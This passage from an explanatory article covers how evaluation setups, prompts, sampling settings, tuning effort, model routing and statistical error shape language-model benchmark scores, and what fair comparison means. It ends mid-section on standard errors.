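# Fair comparison between language models in benchmark papers

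## What goes into a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The announcement of a new model or method usually includes a table with a row for each benchmark, a column for each model and a percentage in each cell. The older or rival models used for comparison are called baselines.

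Each of those percentages depends on both the model and the evaluation setup, which is everything else about the test run. The setup includes the wording of the prompts, the limit on answer length, the hardware or online service that runs the model, and the code that marks the output. Testers have few common standards for it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency opened for comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

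### One question through a test run

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test from 2020, is a good first example because its format is simple. It has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, and the score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. In an example from the machine-learning writer Raschka, a model that gets 14,000 of 16,000 questions right scores 87.5%. Tests of this kind no longer separate the strongest models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls even GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "clearly saturated". But scoring a model on newer tests still involves the same steps, along with additional ones.

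One MMLU question is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, option A, is that the crisis damaged support for the American economic and political model. To give a model this question, the tester puts it into a prompt template, which is the fixed wording and formatting around each question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) shows three templates for this question. Two open with a line that names the subject, two put "Question:" before the question, and one puts "Choices:" before the options. All three end with "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural continuation. Testers usually also put five solved examples before the question (five-shot prompting), which makes the model more likely to reply in the expected form.

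Models trained for conversation also need a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's and the model's turns begin. Testers often use an evaluation library, which is software that runs a benchmark on many models. In the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, the chat template is optional, and according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, turning it on also removes the space that the library otherwise puts between prompt and answer.

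The software then sends the prompt to the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public. Other models are available only through the developer's online interface. Third-party providers also sell access to many open models. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, tested the same open models on the same questions through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned errors or empty replies, and some cut answers short.

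A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to the sampling settings. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token. A higher temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance, and top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government evaluators, mentions the way providers batch requests together as one cause.

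Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much. The context window limits how much text, in tokens, the model can take into account at once, and the output limit caps how much it can write in one answer, including its reasoning. A model that reaches the output limit while still reasoning produces no answer letter to score. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, and several providers allowed less.

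The next step is to extract the answer from the model's output, which may be "A", a sentence, or three paragraphs with the letter near the end. Testers commonly search the text for a pattern such as "Answer: A", but a pattern that matches how one model formats its answers can miss another's. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop lm-evaluation-harness, warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that without the extraction code and the raw outputs, nobody can tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format. When Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave Claude 3 the five-shot prompt they used for other models, it replied in full sentences, so they had to add an instruction to give only a letter.

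Marking MMLU is simple because an answer earns one point if its letter matches the answer key and none otherwise. Open-ended questions have no such key, so testers often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's answers.

A benchmark score also depends on how the results are averaged. The official MMLU script averages over all questions, while some testers average within each subject and then across the 57 subjects. Suppose a model gets 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 50% on a subject with 900. Its average is 54% by question and 70% by subject. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice shifts actual MMLU results by several percentage points (a rise from 50% to 55% is 5 percentage points, but a 10% increase).

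### What an agent benchmark adds

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools and act in a series of steps. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives the agent a real problem report from a popular Python project and the project's code. A model on its own can only produce text about the problem. The scaffold, the software around the model, provides tools for opening files, editing them and running commands. It passes each result back to the model and calls it again until the model stops or reaches the step limit, which is the maximum number of actions or turns allowed on one task. Many sources call the scaffold a harness, a word also used in the names of evaluation libraries.

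The agent also needs a computer to work on, usually a virtual machine or container that isolates it from everything else. Marking depends on the state in which the agent leaves that computer. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent's change must make the failing tests pass without breaking any others. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses scripts to inspect files, application settings and databases after the agent has finished. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the marker checks whether the reservation exists in the database, even if the agent reports that the booking succeeded. A mistake in an early step can spoil all the later ones. Changing the scaffold alone can also change the score considerably, so the score reflects the model and scaffold together.

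Because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, testers often run several attempts per task. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If every attempt has the same independent chance p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of about 94%, with no change in ability. With majority vote, written cons@k or maj@k, the software collects k answers and submits the most common one, so a model that usually gives the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts.

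### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA, the Meta model then at the top, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. In the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed a fault in how the leaderboard's evaluation library, lm-evaluation-harness, split text into tokens. The user expected a later version of the library to raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average.

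Hugging Face ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU: the Berkeley team's original code, which Meta had adapted; the version in Stanford's evaluation library HELM; and the version in lm-evaluation-harness. The prompts differed by only a few words, but the rules for deciding which option a model had chosen differed much more.

The original code looked at the model's probabilities for the next token, but only at those for A, B, C and D, and took the highest. A model whose likeliest next word was something else altogether could still score the point, provided that the right letter came out ahead of the other three. HELM was stricter, because the model had to produce the letter itself. If its most probable token was a stray word ("Zygote", in one illustration), it got nothing. The lm-evaluation-harness code compared whole answers, the letter followed by the full text of the option.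 The probability of an answer $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, after a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. In practice the software adds logarithms:

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. Every additional token can only lower the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some testers divide by the length of the answer. Here are three of the eight models, with scores in per cent:

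| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.9 percentage points lower under lm-evaluation-harness than under HELM. Hugging Face called this a "30% difference", expressing the gap as a share of the lower score. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code but trailed it by 3.9 with lm-evaluation-harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored little above the 25% expected from guessing, except when the software compared whole answers.

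This comparison varied the prompt wording and the selection rule together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Biderman and colleagues later separated them by keeping one MMLU prompt and changing only whether the software compared the four letters or the texts of the four options. Switching from letters to texts lowered Mistral-7B's score from 58.6% to 48.3% and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's from 24.5% to 27.6%. On ARC-Easy, another multiple-choice test, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26.5% when the prompt listed lettered options and the software compared letters, but 72.4% when the prompt held only the question and the software compared answer texts. The model could evidently pick many of the right answers but could not handle the lettered format.

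Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters has its own weakness with chat models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that a model may open with "I believe the answer is", in which case little can be learned about its choice from the first-token probabilities. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers and 34.9% by its first-token probabilities, and the two methods picked different options 51.4% of the time. Mai and Liang had every model write out its letter because many commercial interfaces do not provide token probabilities.

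The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face reran the models. Models had reached the human baseline on MMLU by the time Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* introduced a second version of the leaderboard, which no longer included the test. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had been retired.

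### What the gap between two scores contains

The gap between two published scores reflects differences in the models, the setups, and the tuning effort, as well as chance.

The setup can change a benchmark score enough to reverse the ranking of two models. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared Gemini's 90.04% on MMLU with GPT-4's score, which OpenAI had reported as 86.4%. Mai and Liang point out that GPT-4's score came from ordinary five-shot prompting, while Gemini's came from a more elaborate method in which the model reasons before it answers. With five-shot prompting, Gemini scored 83.7%, which is 6.3 points lower than with the other method and 2.7 points below GPT-4.

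Tuning effort is harder to see because it can differ even when the setups match. Two models may receive the same prompt under the same limits, but one developer may have chosen that prompt after dozens of trials on its own model. Evaluators call this work capability elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it necessary because default settings can hide what a model can do. However, the Network asks testers to tune on questions not used for the final score and to record every setting they tried. Tuning on the scored questions may fit the settings to the peculiarities of those questions, raising the score without a matching gain elsewhere.

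Biderman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of chance that affect a score. A second run on the same questions may give a different score, because the model's answers are sampled at random. The questions are also only a sample of those the test's makers could have written, so another set of equal difficulty might have favoured a different model. Both kinds matter more on small tests such as HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, where each problem is worth about 0.6 of a percentage point.

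The setup's effect on a score depends on the model, so readers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Switching from option texts to letters raised Mistral-7B's score by ten points but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's by three. Mai and Liang ran 25 models on MMLU with prompts as uniform as they could make them. Llama 3 (70B) scored within 0.2 points of the result its developer had published, while Claude 2.1 scored 5.0 points below its published result. Claude 2.1 also needed its own prompt format because Anthropic's interface rejected the standard one.

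## Should models be tested under the same settings or each under its best?

Gemini Ultra's two MMLU scores are both correct, though one puts it above GPT-4 and the other below. Which of them belongs next to GPT-4's depends on what a fair comparison is, and people use the phrase in at least four ways. Let $s(M,e)$ be the score of model $M$ under evaluation setup $e$. A tester who compares models $A$ and $B$ may then be comparing any of these pairs:

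| Meaning of "fair" | Scores compared | What is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched settings | $s(A,e)$ and $s(B,e)$ | The setup |
| Best-per-model settings | $\max_{e \in E} s(A,e)$ and $\max_{e \in E} s(B,e)$ | The range $E$ of setups each model may use |
| Matched budget | The same two maxima, but only over setups that cost at most $b$ | The limit $b$ on tokens, attempts, time or money |
| Product as sold | $s(A,e_A)$ and $s(B,e_B)$ | Only the test; $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the setups customers get |

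In all four, the questions and the marking rule should stay the same.

Suppose that model A scores 70 under setup 1 and 74 under setup 2, while model B scores 72 and 71. B leads by 2 points under setup 1, and A leads by 3 under setup 2. With each model at its best, A leads by 2 (74 to 72). If setup 2 costs three times as much per question and the budget covers only setup 1, B leads. If customers get A with setup 1 and B with setup 2, B leads by 1 (71 to 70). All of these comparisons are correct, and the ranking changes because switching from setup 1 to setup 2 adds 4 points to A's score and takes 1 from B's. If the switch changed both scores by the same amount, B would lead by 2 under either setup.

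*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly this pattern on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With HELM's standard prompt, OpenAI's o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude led 79.7% to 76.2%. With each model on its best prompt, Claude led 80.6% to 78.4%. The margin of error was about 3 points on each score, so the results illustrate how a ranking can reverse when the prompt changes, but they don't establish which model is better.

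### One setup for every model

Matched settings make the comparison a controlled experiment in which only the model changes, so a difference in scores comes from the model or from chance. A shared setup is also cheap to run and easy for others to repeat. HELM, as quoted by Aali and colleagues, adds that simple, generic prompts would steer developers "towards generic language interfaces", so that users would not need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that does well only with a special prompt has a defect, and its score should reflect that.

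Matched settings remain common. For example, the independent tester Artificial Analysis bases its Intelligence Index on one suite of nine evaluations, each with a fixed weight and number of repeats (*Intelligence Benchmarking* page).

A shared setup may suit some models better than others. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude models work better with prompts whose parts are marked off with XML tags (labels in angle brackets), so giving every model the same plain prompt may put Claude models at a disadvantage. The software interface used to reach a model can also affect its score. Many testers send all their requests in one standard format, originally OpenAI's, because nearly every provider accepts it. Epoch AI relays a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test with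 simulated users, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one. A tester who used the standard format for every model would have scored MiniMax's far below what its customers could get.

The bias may also consistently favor a developer's own model, since the developer usually builds its setup while working on that model. Meta has admitted that it does not tune its setup for rivals.

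Testing models under several shared setups partly solves this problem. Aali and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards report results under multiple prompts, so that readers can see how much a ranking depends on the prompt. In the invented example, a reader who saw all four scores would know that A averages 72 and B averages 71.5, and that neither leads reliably.

### A separate setup for each model

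People who build applications usually rewrite a prompt until their chosen model does the job. Sadjoli and colleagues, from SAP and Stanford, therefore distinguish "model-centric" testing, in which the prompt is fixed and only the model varies, from "application-centric" testing, in which the tester picks the best combination of model and prompt. A company choosing a model for one task cares about the combination. If it tests every candidate with the same untuned prompt, it may reject the model that would have performed best after a few hours of prompt tuning.

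One problem with giving each model its best settings is that the settings may be fitted to the test. Epoch AI warns that customising an agent's software for each model "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation", which means making repeated changes and keeping whatever raises the score. Tuning on separate questions does not fully remove this risk, because those questions usually share the format and quirks of the scored ones, so a prompt tuned to those quirks will work on both.

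The other problem is unequal tuning effort, which the scores do not reveal. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulates this on a leaderboard of embedding models, which are related to chatbots but turn text into lists of numbers for search. The leaderboard's software lets contributors supply their own prompts. When one model got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, the overall ranking changed meaningfully. When the others got their worst prompts instead, every model in the study could reach first place with its best prompt, including bge-small, which had been last. The second result is an upper limit on manipulation, while the first is closer to what happens when a well-meaning developer reports whichever prompt worked best during development.

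### Equal tuning budgets

One way to equalize tuning effort is to give each model the same number of trials, but which model wins may depend on that number.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of trials. Their trials were training runs with different hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. A trial could equally be a prompt. The tester draws $B$ settings at random and scores each on validation questions, which are separate from the final test. Call the score of one random trial $V$. The best of $n$ independent trials is no higher than $v$ only if every one of them is no higher than $v$, so the probability of that is $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that the best is lower than $v$ leaves the probability that it equals $v$. The expected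 best score is then

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right)$$

where $\hat P$ is the share of the observed trials that meet the condition. No extra runs are needed, since the developer has already collected the scores while tuning.

If three trials score 60, 66 and 72, the expected score of a single trial is the average, 66, and the formula gives 68.7 for the best of two. Suppose a rival model has the same spread of scores, but its tester made only one attempt and happened to get 66. A table with 72 for the first model and 66 for the rival would show a 6-point lead that came entirely from the two additional attempts and luck.

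Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this formula comes out too low on average whenever $n$ is above 1 and the scores vary. It treats the trials as if the tester could draw the same one twice. Without such repeats, the three scores make three possible pairs, whose best scores are 66, 72 and 72, and the average is 70 instead of 68.7. With the $B$ scores sorted from lowest, $V_{(1)}$, to highest, $V_{(B)}$, the unbiased version is

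$$\hat U_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, V_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $n$ trials in which the $j$-th lowest score is the best. In a simulation with 25 trials, Tang and colleagues found that the older, uncorrected formula on average put the wrong one of two neural networks ahead for values of $n$ from 20 to 25.

Dodge and colleagues tested their method on classifying film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with up to about 10 trials, and the network had the higher expected accuracy with more. Which model is better therefore depends on how many trials a team can run, and a table with only the two final scores doesn't show this.

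These formulas need care when applied to language models because they assume that trials are independent random draws, whereas people who write prompts learn from each attempt, as do most automatic optimisers. A count of trials also leaves out what a developer already knew. Anthropic's staff could probably write a good first prompt for Claude that an outsider would reach only on the twentieth try. Giving each model the same number of trials is still much better than leaving the number undisclosed, and a developer can report it in one line.

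### Do rankings change when every model gets its own prompt?

Two recent studies tuned prompts for every model by the same procedure, which at least makes the effort comparable.

Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks, using five ways of prompting. HELM's standard prompt contained no solved examples and no request for reasoning. A plain variant put the same instruction into the template of DSPy, a programming framework for prompts, and a chain-of-thought variant added an instruction to reason step by step. The other two methods used automatic optimisers, BFRS and MIPROv2. BFRS tried random sets of up to three solved examples and kept the set that scored best on validation questions, while MIPROv2 also used a language model to propose new instructions. Neither optimiser used the test questions, and each optimisation run cost less than $10.

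With the best of the five prompts for each model, accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points on average, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The gains were very uneven. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, gained 12.6 points, and o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the group, gained 2.3. Some of the changes were large:

| Benchmark | Models | Standard prompt | Best prompt for each |
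|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.6 / 57.0 | 68.4 / 64.1 |

Tuning eliminated a 13-point gap on MedCalc-Bench, a change larger than the margin of error, although Claude's final lead is well within that margin. The gap on GPQA grew, so tuning does not always bring models closer together. Averaged across all seven benchmarks, o3 Mini stayed first, but its lead over Claude fell from about 6 points to 3.

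These results are weaker evidence for tuning each model separately than they appear. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the plain DSPy prompt scored 61.4%, the chain-of-thought prompt 66.2% and the optimisers 66.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from letting the models reason. The reversals on MedCalc-Bench, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro also appear when every model gets the same chain-of-thought prompt. A better shared prompt would therefore have produced most of the changes seen with separate tuning. Aali and colleagues also picked the best of the five prompts by its score on the test questions, which slightly raises every model's result through luck.

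Sadjoli and colleagues found bigger changes in the rankings. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own tasks, such as turning requests into database queries. For each model, GPT-4o criticised and revised the instructions over repeated rounds, and a revision survived only if it scored higher on validation questions. They measured the change in ranking with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models before and after. Leaving ties aside,

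$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means that the ranking stayed the same, and −1 means that it reversed. Five models make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.4 means that three of the ten pairs swapped order. The mean over the eight datasets was 0.23, or nearly four swaps in ten. The values ranged from 0.95 on a task of routing user requests, where all the models barely changed, to −0.40 on a task where the model had to play a consultant. On GSM8K, an open model with only 8 billion parameters ranked first after tuning.

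It is hard to say how much of this was due to tuning. Kendall's tau counts a swap between two nearly tied models as heavily as a swap between two models with very different scores. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so nobody knows how much the rankings would have changed on a second run. The optimiser also lowered some scores, so even a tuned score may fall short of a model's best.

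Neither study provides much evidence about current models, most of which reason without being asked. Sadjoli and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and Aali and colleagues tested only one, which gained the least. Epoch AI considers the prompt a small factor for modern reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests. The dispute over prompt wording may be fading for such tests but continuing for agent software, where tuning for each model costs far more than $10.

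### Equal spending

A model can do best under a particular setup only because that setup uses more computation. In the study by Aali and colleagues, the two optimisers' prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer per question than HELM's, while the chain-of-thought prompt, which did about as well, was 164 tokens longer. Giving every model the same computation budget keeps a developer from presenting gains from extra computation as greater ability.

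Running a model at its best setting can now be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page ranks the model, released in November 2026, first out of 74 on the Intelligence Index at its maximum setting. It also lists an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task, making the model the most expensive of the 73 with a listed cost. That ranking is of little use to someone with $5 to spend on each task.

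The weakness of a matched budget is that the result can depend on what the tester chooses to count. A cheap model that writes long answers may win when spending is equal but lose when the number of tokens is equal. Prices also change, so a ranking by dollars can go out of date even if the models don't change.

### Services that route between several models

When a product contains more than one model, it is unclear what its name in a results table refers to. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that sent queries on some topics to its next-best public model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's output). Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with this fallback switched on. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in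 Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, but Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

Fable 5 with fallback scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. Given that 9%, at most 9 of those points came from the second model, Opus 4.8. The treatment of fallbacks can matter much more on tests with more biology and chemistry. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the fallback answers counted, and much lower when testers scored refusals as failures. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th.

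Leaving out the diverted questions changes the test, because the model's own filters in effect choose which questions remain. Testers can at least score rival models on the same remaining questions. On the Agents' Last Exam tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all the tasks, the full service passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

Zoom built a service largely out of other companies' models, sending each query to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. Zoom announced that this "federated" system scored 48.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. UC Today's *Zoom Claims AI Crown with Benchmark Victory Over OpenAI and Google* (2026) put the score at 53.0, above GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini. The headline therefore compares the system with some of the models it probably uses.

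Ranking such a service beside a single model is reasonable if the table compares products, since a customer who wants correct answers need not care how many models produced them. But the ranking misleads readers who take it as evidence about who trained the better model. For that purpose, the natural comparison for Zoom's service would be another combination of the same models, such as a majority vote, at the same cost. A table should at least label the entry. Artificial Analysis does this by adding "Max, Default Fallback" after the name of Claude Fable 5.2, but it still ranks that entry with single models.

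### Which comparison answers which question?

A buyer wants to know what will work for a particular job, so the right comparison is between products within the buyer's budget, as sold, including their fallbacks and refusals. If the buyer has staff to adapt prompts, it makes sense to spend a similar number of hours tuning them for each candidate on the buyer's own examples. A public leaderboard can supply the shortlist, but the results of Sadjoli and colleagues are a reason not to base the final choice on it.

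When a researcher claims that a new training method produces a better model, matched settings are the best way to rule out other explanations for the higher score. Testing under several shared setups is safer than using one, because a single prompt may happen to suit the new model. For agents, Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models. If the new method needs tuning, the baseline should get the same number of tuning trials, and the paper should report the expected best score for each number of trials.

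Safety evaluators often have no interest in rankings. They may need to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack if that person worked hard at it, so they want the highest score that any realistic setup can produce. Best-per-model settings come closest, with strong tools, plenty of attempts and the safeguards switched off. Even then the result is only a lower bound. If $T$ is the set of setups the evaluators tried and $E$ the set of all those an attacker might use, then

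$$\max_{e \in T} s(M,e) \le \max_{e \in E} s(M,e)$$

A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators stopped testing too early. They need to test the model separately with its safeguards on to find out how much of that ability the public can use.

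## How far do prompts, sampling settings and chance move a score?

Two careful testers can each use one setup for every model and still publish different scores. Their prompts or sampling settings may differ, or the gap may be due to chance. Readers need to know roughly how large each effect is to tell whether a 2-point lead reflects a real difference between models.

### Temperature and top-p

For each token it might write next, a model computes a number called a logit. The software turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary into probabilities with the softmax formula, where $T$ is the temperature:

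$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, and one above 1 narrows them. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token A (logit 2) | Token B (logit 1) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Temperature zero needs its separate rule, always taking the top token, because the formula would divide by zero.

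Top-p then applies to these probabilities. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, A and B together have 91%, so C drops out and the software rescales the other two to 73% and 27%. At temperature 2, A and B have only 81%, so C stays in. The effect of each setting depends on the other, so a paper needs to report both.

A reasoning model makes thousands of these choices in a single answer. If token C starts a wrong line of reasoning, it matters whether the chance of picking it is 1.6% or 9%. But a low temperature isn't always safer, because a model that always takes the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics and reasoning.

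### When providers ignore the settings

Testers cannot choose the temperature for many current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature and top-p, and some values return an error, which at least alerts the tester. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it will ignore these settings for that model. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that they are also ignored for two Google models. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

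To check how common this is, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models on OpenRouter for one-word answers in up to 96 categories, such as "Name a tree", first at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0. If a provider applies the setting, the answers should vary less at temperature 0. They did for 58 models. For the other 47, including all the Claude models, GPT-5 and its successors, the answers varied about as much as before. The test may wrongly count some providers as ignoring the setting, because a model that already answers "oak" every time at temperature 1 can't vary less at temperature 0. Even so, a table that gives "temperature 0" for every model may only record what the tester requested.

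The reasoning effort setting can get lost in the same way. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's service through OpenRouter, the setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed equally well at all three effort levels.

Testers can match sampling settings mainly for open models that they run on their own hardware. For many closed models, the closest they can get is running each at its provider's defaults. They then cannot switch off the randomness, so they have to measure it by running the test several times.

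### Four versions of GPQA-Diamond

A prompt for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, needs little more than the question and its four options. But Epoch AI found that four popular evaluation libraries each use a different setup. Some add a system message, an instruction placed before the user's first message.

| Library | Instructions around the question | System message | Default temperature |
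|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 for models reached online |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Reason step by step, then end with a line such as "Answer: A" | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with a line such as "Answer: A" | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

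Epoch AI then tested gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI also reports that developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent testers. The four setups may therefore be roughly interchangeable for this kind of test, but 198 questions are too few to rule out a real effect of a few points.

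### The margin of error

If a model has probability $p$ of getting a randomly chosen question right, its score on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 198}$, or 2.8 percentage points. On about 95% of question sets of this size, the score would fall within two standard errors of the model's true level. So a result of 80% is compatible with a true level from about 74% to 86%.

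The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 2.8^2}$, or 4.0 points. The usual 95% standard requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, which is about 8 points. The required lead shrinks slowly as the test grows, since it takes four times as many questions to halve the error:

| Number of questions | Example | Standard error at 80% | Lead needed, if errors are independent |
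|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 7.3 points | 20 points |
| 198 | GPQA-Diamond | 2.8 | 8 |
| 500 | MATH500 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 16,000 | MMLU | 0.3 | 0.9 |

### Comparing answers question by question

The 8-point threshold assumes that each model answered a separate set of questions. Usually both models answer the same set, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels when the scores are compared. To account for this, the tester needs to know which questions each model got right.

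Let $b$ be the number of questions that only model A got right and $c$ the number that only model B got right. Questions that both got right or both got wrong do not affect the difference, which is $(b-c)/n$. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that A gets 159 of the 198 questions right (80.3%) and B gets 149 (75.3%). Treated as independent, A's 5-point lead has a standard error of 4.2 points and proves nothing. The paired calculation depends on how often the models disagreed:

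| Only A right | Only B right | Lead | Paired standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 5.1 points | 2.1 points | 2.4 |
| 30 | 20 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for such pairs, calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 14 to 4 this is about 3% of the time, so A's lead is probably real. For 30 to 20 it is about 20%, which is weak evidence of a real lead. Both splits give the same two published percentages, so a reader who has only those can't tell which split occurred.

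### More runs or more questions?

Running a test many times averages out the luck in the model's answers, but it does nothing about the luck in which questions the test contains. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of getting question $i$ right on one attempt. If the tester runs all $n$ questions $K$ times and averages the results, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ across questions}}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nK}$$

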